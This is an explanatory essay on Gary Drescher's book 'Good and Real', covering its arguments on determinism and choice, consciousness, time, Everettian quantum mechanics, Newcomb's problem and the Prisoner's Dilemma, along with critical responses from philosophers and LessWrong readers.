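# Gary Drescher's "Good and Real": its argument and its reception

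## What is "Good and Real", and what does it set out to explain?

*Good and Real: Demystifying Paradoxes from Physics to Ethics* is a 2006 book in which the computer scientist Gary Drescher tries to reconcile two pictures of the world. In one, everything, including human beings, follows physical law from moment to moment, and nothing intervenes from outside. In the other, people have conscious experiences, choose between courses of action, and ought to do some things and not others. Drescher holds that both pictures are true and that the apparent conflicts between them come from correctable mistakes in reasoning.

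If a person's thoughts are movements of atoms, where does her experience come from? If physics settles what she will do, what is left for her to decide? And if right and wrong are not part of physics, why should she keep an inconvenient promise? Tom Clark (2006), in a review also titled *Good and Real*, thinks the worries about choice and morality trouble people most. Clark, who promotes naturalism, the view that nature is all there is, finds that people suspect fatalism when they hear that their choices have causes, and relativism or nihilism when they hear that morality has no supernatural basis.

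### Mechanism, determinism and fatalism

A universe is mechanical, in the sense used here, if everything in it follows a fixed set of rules that make no exception for minds. According to Penguin Random House's description of the book, many scientists suspect that a simple formalism, "perhaps even deterministic", could ultimately describe the universe. The rules need not be deterministic, because they could include chance, as the rules of a board game include dice, and the universe would still be mechanical.

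*Causal Determinism*, Carl Hoefer's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines determinism as the view that, given the way things are at a time *t*, natural law fixes how they go thereafter. In logical terms, the world is deterministic if its complete state at *t*, together with the laws of nature, entails its state at every later time. The description has to cover the whole world, because otherwise an influence from far away could arrive later and change the outcome. For many physical theories the entailment also holds in reverse, so the present state and the laws fix the past. Drescher has to deal with that symmetry when he discusses the apparent flow of time.

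None of this requires anyone to be able to predict the future. Hoefer points out that no finite intelligence could have enough computing power to do so in a world remotely like ours, and that chaos can make even a small system impossible to predict over a limited period.

In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher illustrated this with a computer program that simulates a world with somewhat intelligent agents in it. The program specifies the starting conditions and how to calculate everything that happens next, so what will happen is fully determined. One agent stands between some fruit and a cliff. It works out that moving one way would get it the fruit and moving the other way would send it over the edge. It likes fruit and dislikes falling, so it moves toward the fruit.

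Fatalism, unlike determinism, holds that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Hoefer traces it to the will or foreknowledge of gods, or to some purpose in the universe, rather than to natural law. In Drescher's simulated world, determinism is true and fatalism is plainly false. The agent gets the fruit because it compared the two moves, and an agent that saw no point in comparing them would probably get less fruit and fall more often. Philosophers distinguished determinism from fatalism long before Drescher, and his more contentious claims concern what follows from the distinction.

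### From learning machines to philosophy

Drescher came to these questions from artificial intelligence. He took his doctorate in computer science at MIT with the thesis *Made-up minds* (1989), supervised by Seymour Papert, and in 1991 MIT Press published a book of the same title about how a mind acquires concepts. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had held that infants build up basic concepts through their own activity, such as the concept of an object that still exists when out of sight. Drescher wrote a program, the schema mechanism, that was meant to learn in a similar way. Ramstad's *A Constructive Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (1992) describes it as controlling a simulated robot and gathering information about the causes and effects of actions in the robot's world. The program's basic unit, a schema, links a context and an action to an expected result. According to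 Random House's description of *Made-Up Minds*, Drescher also used the program to elaborate and test Piaget's theory.

The blogger Peter (2016), reviewing Drescher's *Made-Up Minds*, found about 80% of the book dull but credited it with a detailed model of how infants could develop complex concepts from minimal innate knowledge.

In *Good and Real*, Drescher writes that choosing is a mechanical process. He has in mind what he calls a choice machine, a mechanism that works out what would be the case if it took each action and then acts on its preferences among those results. A program that learns what each action leads to already has half of this machinery, and Drescher had tried to build some of it before he wrote the book.

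By 2006 Drescher was an independent scholar who had recently been a visiting fellow at the Center for Cognitive Studies at Tufts University, according to the author note for *Good and Real*. MIT Press published the book that May under its Bradford Books imprint, at xiv + 347 pages. Librarians filed it under mechanism, philosophy of mind and ethics, but not physics, although no chapter is longer than the one on quantum mechanics.

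The book found a following on LessWrong, a group blog and forum about rationality and artificial intelligence that the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on rationality, reductionism, physics and ethics, first for the blog Overcoming Bias and then for LessWrong. The essays, known as the Sequences, cover much of the same material as Drescher's book. Drescher closed his 2009 talk by suggesting that Yudkowsky and others might be converging on a more rigorous theory than his own. The LessWrong member who transcribed the talk remarked that people on the site had recommended the book many times.

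### How Drescher handles a paradox

Drescher presents each topic in the book as a paradox, by which he means two arguments that both look airtight but whose conclusions cannot both be true. He compares this to adding up a table of numbers by rows, then by columns, and getting different totals. Suppose the top row holds 3 and 5 and the bottom row 4 and 6. By rows, the sum is 8 + 10 = 18. Someone who adds by columns and gets 7 + 12 = 19 has made a mistake, not discovered a problem with arithmetic. The mismatch alone does not show where the mistake is, and adding the rows again will not find it. They have to recheck the columns until they see that 5 + 6 is 11.

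Drescher distinguishes between countering an argument, which means giving another argument for the opposite conclusion, and invalidating it, which means finding a false premise or a step that does not follow. A firm rebuttal needs both, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. A paradox already contains the counterargument, so people still need to find the error. Drescher warns that until they do, the two sides can keep countering each other indefinitely, each thinking it has answered the other.

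Choice under determinism is a good test case. People evidently deliberate, and doing so gets them things they want. The opposing argument is that physical law already settles everything that will happen, nobody can change what it has settled, and there is no point in acting for the sake of something nobody can change, so choice is an illusion or at best a waste of effort. The fact that agents who deliberate get more of what they want counts against this argument but doesn't show where it goes wrong. Drescher also tries to find the flaw. In a passage that Clark quotes, he defines choice as a process of examining what would be the case under different actions and then selecting one by preference. That process either takes place or it doesn't, and he argues that denying it really took place because its outcome was predetermined is like denying that a motor really exerted force because the force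 was predetermined. As the title of chapter 5 puts it, "inalterability does not imply futility".

The motor comparison shows that a process of weighing and selecting can occur in a deterministic world. Someone who thinks a real choice requires more than one open future will reply that Drescher has avoided the problem by redefining choice. According to Clark, Drescher answers that a non-physical something behind our goal-seeking would explain nothing about it. This leaves his opponents to say what the extra ingredient does, which seems fair, though it will not satisfy anyone who takes the experience of open alternatives as evidence in its own right.

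A LessWrong commenter on the 2009 talk complained that Drescher concedes too much when he calls events inalterable. Suppose the laws are L, the earlier state of the universe is E, and the agent does A. Determinism rules out L and E both holding without the agent doing A. This makes not doing A impossible only if L and E could not have been otherwise, which determinism does not imply. Logicians call overlooking this condition a modal scope fallacy. The commenter thought that Drescher's main argument survives the objection, which seems right. If anything, the correction makes his argument easier, because he does not need the premise that nobody could have done otherwise, whereas someone who believes that choice is futile does.

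Drescher thinks the same kind of repair applies to much more than choice. Penguin Random House summarizes his general thesis this way: "a missing technical linchpin" can make the quest for objectivity seem impossible until someone supplies the fix. In his view, people decide that consciousness must lie outside the physical world, or that morality must be a matter of opinion, because they lack one piece of the explanation. Clark's review indicates what the pieces are. The one for consciousness is a system that represents its own episodes of representing. The one for quantum mechanics is Hugh Everett's formulation, in which the wave function never collapses and every outcome occurs in some branch. The one for ethics is what Drescher calls a subjunctive relation, the link between an action and what would be the case if one took it, whether or not the action is the cause.

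The general idea that old philosophical problems have technical solutions is a conjecture, and Drescher has developed some of his proposed solutions further than others. In a 2009 talk, he said that a fully convincing case about choice would require a convincing theory of the subjunctive relation, which the talk did not present and the book only sketches.

### The eight chapters and their order

Drescher arranges the material as follows.

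| Chapter | Pages | What Drescher does in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction: framing the big picture | 1–34 | He introduces the mechanical view and the paradoxes it seems to create. |
| 2. Dust to lust: how groups of atoms can think and feel | 35–90 | He describes consciousness as something that a sufficiently complex mechanism can have. |
| 3. Going without the flow: the frozen stream of time | 91–122 | He argues that past, present and future are equally real, and explains why time nonetheless seems to flow. |
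| 4. Quantum certainty | 123–178 | He defends Everett's reading of quantum mechanics, on which the universe as a whole is deterministic. |
| 5. Deterministic choice, part 1: inalterability does not imply futility | 179–224 | He argues that it makes sense to act for a goal even though nobody can alter the future. |
| 6. Deterministic choice, part 2: Newcomb's problem and beyond | 225–272 | He extends this to a puzzle about a reliable predictor, in which one acts for the sake of something one's action does not cause. |
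| 7. Deriving ought from is | 273–320 | He applies the same reasoning to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that pits self-interest against cooperation, and draws an ethics from it. |
| 8. The anticlimactic meaning of life | 321–332 | He closes with a short chapter on life's meaning. |

In chapters 2 to 4, which take up 144 pages, Drescher argues that the person choosing is a mechanism, that the future is as real as the past, and that quantum physics offers no escape from determinism. A reader who rejected any of these claims could avoid the problem in chapter 5. Clark asks why, if the claims are true, anyone should bother to act for the sake of what already exists. Drescher then spends 142 pages explaining how there can be choice, and ethics based on it, without an open future.

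The book's parts depend on each other to different degrees. Chapter 7 relies heavily on chapter 6, because its case for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma uses the same non-causal link between action and outcome that Drescher defends for Newcomb's problem. Anyone who rejects that link in Newcomb's problem has little reason to accept the ethics of chapter 7.

The account of choice and morality depends more loosely on the physics, so it need not fail if Everett's interpretation, which remains controversial, is wrong. In the 2009 talk Drescher said that the universe need only be "deterministic enough" for his conclusions to apply. In his view, choice does not need randomness, "although a little randomness doesn't hurt". An example of Hoefer's in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how near-determinism could be enough. In a world that obeys deterministic laws except that, once in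 a thousand years, particles appear spontaneously somewhere in a region with a radius of a thousand light-years, determinism is strictly false, but every worry about human freedom remains. The physics chapters therefore mainly present the problem in its hardest form.

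## How does the book fit consciousness, time and quantum physics into a mechanical universe?

In chapter 2, Drescher proposes that a system is conscious when it represents its own episodes of representing. A thermostat registers the temperature, but it doesn't register that it has done so. A person who sees a red apple can also notice that she is seeing it, and can later remember seeing it. Clark stresses that Drescher identifies consciousness with the right type of recursion, rather than treating it as something extra that the recursion generates.

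### The Cartesian Camcorder

Drescher explained his account of consciousness to Luke Muehlhauser, an analyst at a grantmaking organization who was investigating which beings deserve moral concern. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gary Drescher, July 18, 2016* (2016), sensations and thoughts are unconscious when they occur. An internal memory system, which Drescher calls the Cartesian Camcorder, records some of them. Other parts of the mind can replay a recording, immediately or later, and this replaying makes the person conscious of the event. The system can also record the replaying, much as people can film themselves watching a film.

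The name recalls the "Cartesian theater", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's mocking label for the idea that everything in the brain comes together somewhere for an inner spectator. That spectator would itself need explaining, whereas the viewers in Drescher's model are just more mechanisms. The recordings describe an event in concepts the agent already has, rather than as raw sense data, and include how the event relates to the agent and to other objects. Someone who remembers catching a ball therefore remembers a ball and her own hand rather than patches of light.

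The model also explains why experiences seem to be conscious from the start. A person can check whether a thought is conscious only by examining it, and examining it makes it conscious. So the check always comes out positive, just as a refrigerator light is on whenever anyone opens the door.

To explain qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red, Drescher takes another idea from the programming language Lisp. A Lisp program can create a symbol called a gensym, which has "no parts or properties, as far as the Lisp program can discern", apart from being that symbol and no other. The program can test whether two variables point to the same gensym, but it can't detect anything else that distinguishes one gensym from another. Drescher suggests that the brain passes sensations to the Camcorder in a similar form, so that the Camcorder can tell red from green but has no information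 about how the brain computed either of them.

On the gensym model, qualia are ineffable because a person lacks access to the structure behind them, whereas philosophers often connect ineffability with her privileged access to her own mind. A scientist examining her neurons could in principle see the structure behind her sensation of red, but she cannot. A richer version of the model could account for qualia that people can partly describe. If the brain also passed along the distance between colors, orange would seem closer to red than to blue, though the colors would be no easier to put into words.

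The obvious objection is that this account leaves out experience itself. A robot could record its own states, label colors with gensyms and report that red is indescribable, and still might not experience anything. Drescher's identity claim implies that the objector is treating one thing as two, and the gensym model explains why people would make that mistake. By his own standard, a good reply has to find the faulty step in the opposing argument. The gensym comparison finds one in the popular argument that experience can't be physical because nobody can describe it in physical terms. It is a weaker reply to someone who finds a robot without experience conceivable, because explaining why a mechanism would believe that experience is something extra does not show that the belief is false.

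Drescher also distinguishes between two kinds of control system. A situation-action system, such as a thermostat or perhaps an insect, has a fixed response to each type of situation. A prediction-value system, like a choice machine, picks the action whose predicted results it values most. Drescher told Muehlhauser that pure situation-action systems probably have no conscious experience. Muehlhauser thought that a designer could in principle add algorithms that would make such a system conscious of its reflexes. Drescher agreed, noting that people sneeze by reflex yet know what sneezing feels like. This fits the Camcorder model, in which awareness of a reflex depends on whether anything records it. Drescher still thinks that consciousness requires a model of the world that could in principle be part of a prediction-value system, even if the part that assigns values is missing.

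Drescher gives a similar account of pain. He suggests that people are hard-wired to avoid certain sensations, notice this tendency in themselves and mistake it for a property of the sensations. On a common philosophical view, by contrast, people avoid pain because they recognize that it is bad in itself. Drescher's evidence is pain asymbolia, a condition in which patients apparently receive normal pain signals but show no drive to escape them. This suggests that the signal and the avoidance are separable, although a defender of the common view could say that what these patients feel is no longer pain in the full sense.

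Drescher does not claim to have a finished theory of consciousness. In Open Philanthropy's notes, he calls his intuitions about which algorithms produce experience "pre-theoretical" and worries that neuroscience and artificial intelligence might not yet be advanced enough for a compelling model of human consciousness.

### Time without a flow

Chapter 3 must explain why people experience time as passing in a universe where nothing passes. Since Einstein, physicists have located events in a four-dimensional spacetime, with time as one of the dimensions. As Clark summarizes the chapter, no cursor moves along that dimension making each moment real in turn. Last week and next week are as real as today, just as distant places are as real as this one. This static picture is a natural reading of relativity but doesn't follow directly from it, since some philosophers accept the physics and still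 hold that only the present exists.

If this picture is right, it is puzzling that people remember yesterday and not tomorrow, because the basic laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time. A film of two billiard balls colliding looks normal played backward, but a film of an egg breaking does not. In the 1870s the physicist Josef Loschmidt raised this problem, now known as Loschmidt's paradox, against Ludwig Boltzmann's attempt to derive the growth of entropy, roughly disorder, from mechanics. For every motion in which entropy grows, the same laws allow the reverse motion, in which it shrinks.

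Drescher describes a simulation in which a few large, fast balls move among many small, slow ones. A large ball pushes the small ones aside and leaves a cleared lane behind it. When a film of the simulation runs backward, lanes open up in front of the large balls before anything has hit the small ones. A viewer can tell which way the film is running, even though each collision looks normal in either direction.

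Suppose the simulation starts at time 0, with each ball's velocity set independently of the others. As the simulation runs forward, wakes form and entropy grows. The same happens when it runs backward from time 0 under the same laws, so entropy grows with distance from the starting state in both directions. Drescher therefore uses "pastward" to mean toward that state and "futureward" to mean away from it. "Down" needed a similar correction once people knew that the Earth was round, because it then meant toward the center rather than in one fixed direction.

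In both futureward directions, collisions leave the balls correlated. For example, a ball of mass 3, moving at a speed of either 2 or 4 with equal probability, hits a resting ball of mass 1 head-on. If no energy is lost, the heavy ball ends up at half its original speed and the light one at one and a half times that speed. The final speeds are 1 and 3 in the first case, and 2 and 6 in the second. The heavy ball's speed can therefore be worked out exactly from the light ball's after the collision, though the light ball's speed gave no information about it beforehand, when the light ball was at rest in both cases.

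The collision raises the mutual information between the two balls from 0 bits to 1. Mutual information is the sum of the uncertainties about each ball minus the uncertainty about the pair. Before the collision that is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and afterward it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The uncertainty about the pair stays at 1 bit throughout, as reversible laws require. The total seems to grow only if someone describes each ball separately and ignores the correlation between them.

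Drescher explains all this without using the standard term, "mutual information". In the LessWrong thread *Recommended reading for new rationalists*, one reader praised the chapter as a "really interesting demystification" of Loschmidt's paradox but regretted that Drescher went to such lengths to avoid the term, which the reader thought would have made the explanation easier to follow and to connect with existing literature. The same reader similarly complained that chapter 2 makes a point about isomorphism, a structure-preserving match between two systems, without using the word.

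A wake is a record of where the large ball was a moment ago, and memories are records in the same sense. The brain forms them by creating a little local order at the cost of more disorder elsewhere, and they carry information only about earlier states. At every moment in a person's life, a version of her remembers the moments before it and none of those after it. Each version feels as if she has just arrived from the one before, which is enough to produce the impression that time flows, although nothing in spacetime moves.

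The argument depends on the special state at time 0, because entropy would have decreased if the balls had started with just the right correlations. Drescher's example shows how laws with no direction in time can still produce an arrow of time, provided that the universe has such a special state somewhere. It doesn't explain why the universe has one, a question Boltzmann's followers also face.

### Quantum mechanics without collapse

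In the usual textbook account of quantum mechanics, the future is not fixed. A particle's wave function, the mathematical object that describes its state, changes deterministically until someone makes a measurement, then collapses at random to a single result. Some popularizers conclude that conscious observers help create reality, and Clark cites the film *What the Bleep Do We Know* as an example. In chapter 4, Drescher rejects both the randomness and the special role for observers.

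Drescher follows the physicist Hugh Everett, who proposed in 1957 that the wave function never collapses. When an observer measures a particle that could be in either of two places, the combined state of particle and observer splits into two parts, called branches. In one branch the particle is on the left and the observer has seen it there, and in the other it is on the right and she has seen it there. The combined state evolves deterministically, but the observer in each branch sees one result that she could not have predicted.

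Drescher was working on a simplified version of this idea long before the book. *Demystifying Quantum Mechanics* (Drescher, 1988) defines an artificial universe with deterministic laws and only local interactions. This universe still shows what he regards as the fundamental quantum phenomenon, that superposed states interfere with each other only to the extent that no observation distinguishes them. As in Everett's theory, this trade-off between interference and observation follows from the basic rules, without a separate law of collapse.

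A standard experiment with real light shows how the trade-off works. A half-silvered mirror splits a beam into two paths, and a second one recombines them in front of two detectors. Quantum mechanics assigns each path to a detector a number called an amplitude. The probability of a final state is the square of the sum of the amplitudes of all paths that lead to it.

| | Amplitudes of the two paths | Probability with no record of the path | Probability with a record of the path |
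|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | ½ and ½ | (½ + ½)² = 1 | (½)² + (½)² = ½ |
| Detector 2 | ½ and −½ | (½ − ½)² = 0 | (½)² + (−½)² = ½ |

The two paths to detector 2 cancel out when nothing records which one the light took, so no light arrives there. If something along the way does record the path, even a single displaced atom, the two paths lead to different final states. Their amplitudes then can't cancel, and each detector fires half the time. An observer matters only as another physical thing whose state depends on the path, so Drescher denies that minds collapse anything. Penguin Random House writes that he sees "no special connection between quantum phenomena and consciousness".

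The artificial universe also has a counterpart of the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen experiment, in which measurements on two particles far apart give matching results, as if one particle had instantly affected the other. On Everett's view, both results occur at each end, and the branches match up only when signals from the two ends meet, so nothing has to travel faster than light.

Drescher's invented universe can show that a world without collapse, and without chance in its laws, could look random to those who live in it. That is roughly what he needs to answer an opponent who says that quantum experiments have already ruled out determinism, though it cannot show that the real universe works the same way. Peter, the blogger who also reviewed *Made-Up Minds*, wrote in 2009 that the quantum section begins and ends well but has a dense middle that takes a lot of effort and adds little.

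Followers of Everett face a harder problem in explaining what probability means if every outcome occurs. Suppose quantum theory gives one result of an experiment a probability of 90% and the other 10%. Both will happen, each to a version of the experimenter, so it is unclear what she should be 90% sure of. Counting the two versions equally would give each result 50%. Everettians commonly reply that, after the branching but before she looks, each version is uncertain which branch she is in, and they offer various arguments for weighting branches by squared amplitude. The trade-off in Drescher's artificial universe explains when amplitudes can cancel, but not why their squares should guide anyone's expectations.

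Philosophers also dispute what a branch is. Blackshaw and Franklin (2026), in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, explain that the modern version identifies branching with decoherence, the process by which a system's surroundings come to record its state. This version treats branches as real because they are stable patterns in the wave function. Blackshaw and Franklin call this approach philosophically controversial. Drescher's theory of mind similarly holds that being conscious is just having the right organization, so a reader who accepts chapter 2 has less reason to object to treating branches this way.

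Most physicists do not share Drescher's many-worlds view. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 poll of 1,675 readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society. The Copenhagen interpretation, a family of views close to the textbook account, came first with 35.7%. Many-worlds was the second most popular named interpretation, with 11%, but "no opinion" and "other" each drew more responses. This was an open online poll rather than a random sample, though a survey by the journal *Nature* found almost the same support for Copenhagen, 36%. Epistemic interpretations, which treat the wave function as a description of what someone knows or expects, came second in that survey with 17%.

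### Are other possible universes just as real?

According to a reader in *Recommended reading for new rationalists*, Drescher tries to show in chapter 8 that the concept of existence serves no useful purpose and that our universe is no more real than any other possible one.

The book's earlier chapters suggest why existence might make no difference from inside a universe. If two universes had exactly the same laws and history but only one existed, and if consciousness is a matter of organization, the people in both would have the same thoughts, including the thought that they exist. They could not find out by observation which universe they were in. The philosopher David Lewis defended a related view, that "actual" works like "here" and merely refers to the speaker's own world.

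Opponents can reply that a universe that does not exist contains no people and no thoughts, so the comparison assumes what it is meant to prove. The view also makes it harder to justify learning from experience. Many possible universes match ours exactly until tomorrow and then fall into chaos. If all of them are equally real, people need a reason to expect their own to stay orderly, much as Everettians need a reason to weight some branches more than others.

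Readers in the thread disagreed about what to call this position. One had recommended the book as a defense of "non-nihilistic materialism", and the reader who described the argument about existence questioned that description. Others answered that it referred to moral nihilism, the view that nothing is right or wrong, which Drescher rejects. The reader who had questioned it accepted this but wasn't sure whether denying existence counts as nihilism or as solipsism, noting that translators of Buddhist philosophy use "nihilism" for the view that nothing exists. Nihilism in that sense fits Drescher poorly, since he gives other possible universes the same status as ours and does not say that ours is absent.

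## How does the book get from determined choices to ethics, and does the argument work?

Chapters 5 to 7 make a single argument, which begins with a machine choosing where to walk and ends with a principle close to the Golden Rule. Drescher gave a shorter version in his 2009 talk. The steps are as follows.

1. Choosing is a computation over what would be the case if one acted, and a fixed outcome does not make it futile.
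2. What would be the case if one acted can include things that the action does not cause. One can therefore have a choice about such things.
3. In Newcomb's problem, one should take only the larger box, because it would then contain a million dollars. This holds even if one can already see the million.
4. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with a similar reasoner, one should cooperate, because the other player would then cooperate too.
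5. The people one helps need not be the people who help one. The same reasoning therefore supports acting toward others as one would like others to act in similar situations.

Anyone who thinks choice and determinism are compatible can accept step 1. Drescher adds that natural selection in a large enough simulated world would favor creatures that choose this way. The disputes start with step 2.

### Choosing the past by raising a hand

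In the 2009 talk, Drescher defines a property, P. The complete state of the universe at some moment has P if the laws of physics, applied to that state, lead to his right hand being up a billion years later. If he wants the universe to have had P a billion years ago, he need only raise his hand now, and if he wants it to have lacked P, he can keep his hand down. He thinks he has exactly as much choice about P as about his hand, because in a deterministic universe neither can be altered. He does not change the past or, in the ordinary sense, cause it.

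P gives him very little power, since it is a fact about the past defined by what his hand does now. He can't use it to choose past weather, for example. The example also depends on what would have been different if he had kept his hand down. Under determinism, either the distant past would have been different or the laws would have failed somewhere. Drescher keeps the laws and lets the past vary. David Lewis's account of "would" statements keeps most of the past and allows a small violation of law shortly before the act. Drescher mentions Lewis's account in the talk but doubts that it is the right one for making choices.

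Causal decision theorists, who hold that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects, tend to side with Lewis here. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses the intuition that the universe's initial conditions would have been the same had you chosen differently. He notes that many philosophers think giving up this intuition would cause problems for causal decision theory.

Causal theorists can also accept everything Drescher says about P and still stop at step 1. The agent in his simulated world reaches the fruit because its move takes it there. Causal theorists ignore the past when choosing because acts have no effect on it, not because it can't change. Drescher attributes fatalism and the causal view to the same false intuition, that it is pointless to act for the sake of what one cannot change or cause. His refutation of fatalism addresses only "change", and he uses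 Newcomb's problem to try to refute the part about "cause".

### Newcomb's problem

A benefactor offers you two boxes. A small transparent one holds $1,000, and a large opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A few minutes ago, the benefactor took a detailed snapshot of the local state of the universe and ran a simulation, faster than real time, to predict your choice. The million is in the box only if the simulation showed you taking that box alone. In effect, the benefactor has checked whether the past had a property like P and made the million depend on the result.

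Evidential decision theorists hold that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice you make. Taking one box then has an expected value of 1,000,000*p* dollars, and taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000 dollars. One box is better when *p* is above 50.05%, which is only slightly better than chance. At 90% accuracy, the two values are $900,000 and $101,000.

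Causal decision theorists reject this way of calculating. The opaque box is already full or empty, so they assign the same probability *f* to its being full whichever act you choose. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000*f*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000*f* + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *f* is. Drescher imagines a friend who can see into the opaque box. The friend would always tell you to take both. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 31% favored two boxes and 21% one box, while 47% gave some other answer.

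Drescher's main evidence is that people who take only one box leave much richer. Causal theorists reply that the benefactor is rewarding irrationality, like an examiner who gives points only for wrong answers. Drescher finds this reply highly suspect because the person facing the boxes, unlike the exam-taker, knows about the arrangement and can take it into account. But this difference helps him less than it seems to, because an exam-taker who knew the grading scheme could raise her mark by writing wrong answers, whereas declining the $1,000 doesn't change what is in the other box.

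### Between correlation and cause

The blogger Peter McCluskey agrees with Drescher's conclusions but not with his reasoning. Drescher treats the subjunctive relation as stronger than a correlation but weaker than a causal relation. McCluskey can't see why it should count as more than a correlation unless it is equivalent to a causal relation. He would rather say that taking one box causes the money to be there, in a counterintuitive sense of "causes".

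McCluskey suggests that people make a choice at one time and notice at another that it is irrevocable. If the real choice came before the snapshot, ordinary causation could explain the money. He thinks Drescher almost reaches this answer in discussing Kavka's toxin puzzle. In that puzzle, someone will pay you a fortune tonight if you sincerely intend to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it.

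Drescher needs a relation that connects a choice to a prediction someone made earlier, and a correlation would not be enough. Clark mentions that Drescher leads up to Newcomb's problem with the example of safely crossing a street, which helps show why. A careful pedestrian crosses only when the road is clear, so her crossing is strongly correlated with clear roads. That doesn't mean an approaching truck would be gone if she stepped out in front of it. The relation Drescher needs has to exclude this inference.

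Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky developed separately, offers one way to draw the line and so answers McCluskey in outline. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he summarizes it as choosing as though one controlled the output of the abstract computation one is carrying out, wherever that computation appears. The benefactor's simulation and the person choosing carry out the same computation, so they get the same result without either causing the other, as two people do when they correctly add the same numbers. The truck carries out no such computation, so the pedestrian's decision has no bearing on where it is.

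It also creates a new problem. To evaluate an act that one will not choose, one has to suppose that a computation gives an output it does not give, which is mathematically impossible. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises this objection to a related theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If that applied here, supposing the wrong output would prove both that the opaque box is empty and that it holds a million. Yudkowsky and Soares identify how to handle such suppositions as the main open question for their theory. Drescher called the arguments in his talk "merely intuitive".

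### When the million is in plain view

In a stranger version of step 3, both boxes are transparent. The benefactor simulates what you would do if you saw a million dollars in the larger box, and puts it there only if you would then take that box alone. Drescher says that even if you do see the million, you should leave the $1,000 behind. He reasons that if you were to take both boxes, the earlier state of the universe would have been different, the simulation would have come out differently, and the larger box would not contain the million, "even though in fact it does, and even though that can't change".

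Drescher calls the book's approach a "modified evidentialist theory", but ordinary evidentialists would disagree with him here and take both boxes. Once you can see the million, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that it's missing, and $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000. Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class were really evidentialists, since many agreed after some discussion that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes.

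Drescher's modification has to let people disregard what they see in some cases but not in others. A pedestrian who sees a truck must not reason that there would be no truck if she crossed, because she could be killed. But Drescher wants someone who sees a million dollars in a box to reason that the million would not be there if she took both boxes. The difference is presumably that the money depends on a simulation of her decision and the truck does not.

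Schwarz's criticism is aimed at Yudkowsky and Soares, but much of it also applies to Drescher. If you take both transparent boxes, you are certain to get $1,000 more than if you take one. Schwarz also disputes that one-boxers do better. Among people who see a million dollars in front of them, those who take both boxes leave with more. One-boxers do better only if one also counts how often each kind of person gets to see the million. He concedes that counting this is legitimate, and that in cases like these neither side can prove its judgment right from neutral premises.

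In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) defends taking one box in both versions. Greene compares decision theory to a drug trial, where the result depends on which variable the experimenter sets. If the experimenter assigns acts to people while leaving the predictions as they are, those who take both boxes always get $1,000 more. If the experimenter assigns them decision theories before the predictor examines them, those with a one-boxing theory tend to get $1 million and the rest $1,000. Greene thinks decision theorists should run the second experiment.

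This supports Drescher's verdict using only ordinary causes, without his subjunctive relation. Its support for the act of taking one box is less clear. A causal theorist can agree that it is better to be the sort of person who takes one box, and would gladly become one before the prediction, but still think that such a person makes a mistake when choosing. Greene in effect answers that a theory of rational choice should be judged by how well its users do. The experiment will persuade readers who already agree, but Drescher also set out to convince those who don't.

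### Cooperating with someone like oneself

The Prisoner's Dilemma has no predictor. Two players each write down "cooperate" or "defect" without communicating. They play only once, and each cares only about their own money. Drescher's talk uses these payoffs.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You $99, other $99 | You $0, other $100 |
| You defect | You $100, other $0 | You $1, other $1 |

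Defecting earns each player a dollar more, whatever the other does. But Drescher assumes that both players can find the correct solution and know this about each other. Each can then predict the other's move by solving the problem herself, just as she can predict someone else's answer to a sum by adding the numbers. Since both will find the same correct move, they will get $99 each if that move is to cooperate and $1 each if it is to defect, so each should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had earlier called reasoners of this kind "superrational".

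The evidential calculation resembles the one for Newcomb's problem. If the other player matches your move with probability *m*, cooperating is worth 99*m* and defecting is worth *m* + 100(1 − *m*), or 100 − 99*m*. Cooperating is better when *m* exceeds 100/198, about 50.5%. Causal theorists again object that the other player's move does not depend on yours. If she cooperates with probability *c* whatever you do, cooperating is worth 99*c* and defecting is worth 99*c* + 1.

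Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are "one and the same problem", with each prisoner in the position of Newcomb's chooser. This equivalence would help Drescher only with readers who already accept his answer to one of the puzzles. Lewis thought it rational to defect. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, denies the equivalence.

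Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written extensively about decision theory on LessWrong, also thinks Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma differ, and he calls the difference a fatal flaw in chapter 7. His exchange with Yudkowsky in *Recommended reading for new rationalists* is mainly about incentives. The benefactor in Newcomb's problem gains nothing by outwitting you, and you can't profit by trying to outthink a simulation that has all the same thoughts you do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would gain a dollar by defecting while the other still cooperated. Each therefore has a motive to look for a way of reasoning that the other won't share, and Drescher's argument works only if neither finds one.

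Yudkowsky agreed that the incentives differ and that this might complicate the problem's logical structure. He suggested that deciding to spend effort searching for a way to defect could itself count as defecting, or as defecting with some probability. If similar players make that decision in the same way, a player who starts searching should expect the other to be searching too. This is a good reply for players who are alike from the beginning, but it is weaker for players who might already differ, because one may find a way to defect that the other would never have looked for. Dai's objection therefore seems to limit the argument more than refute it.

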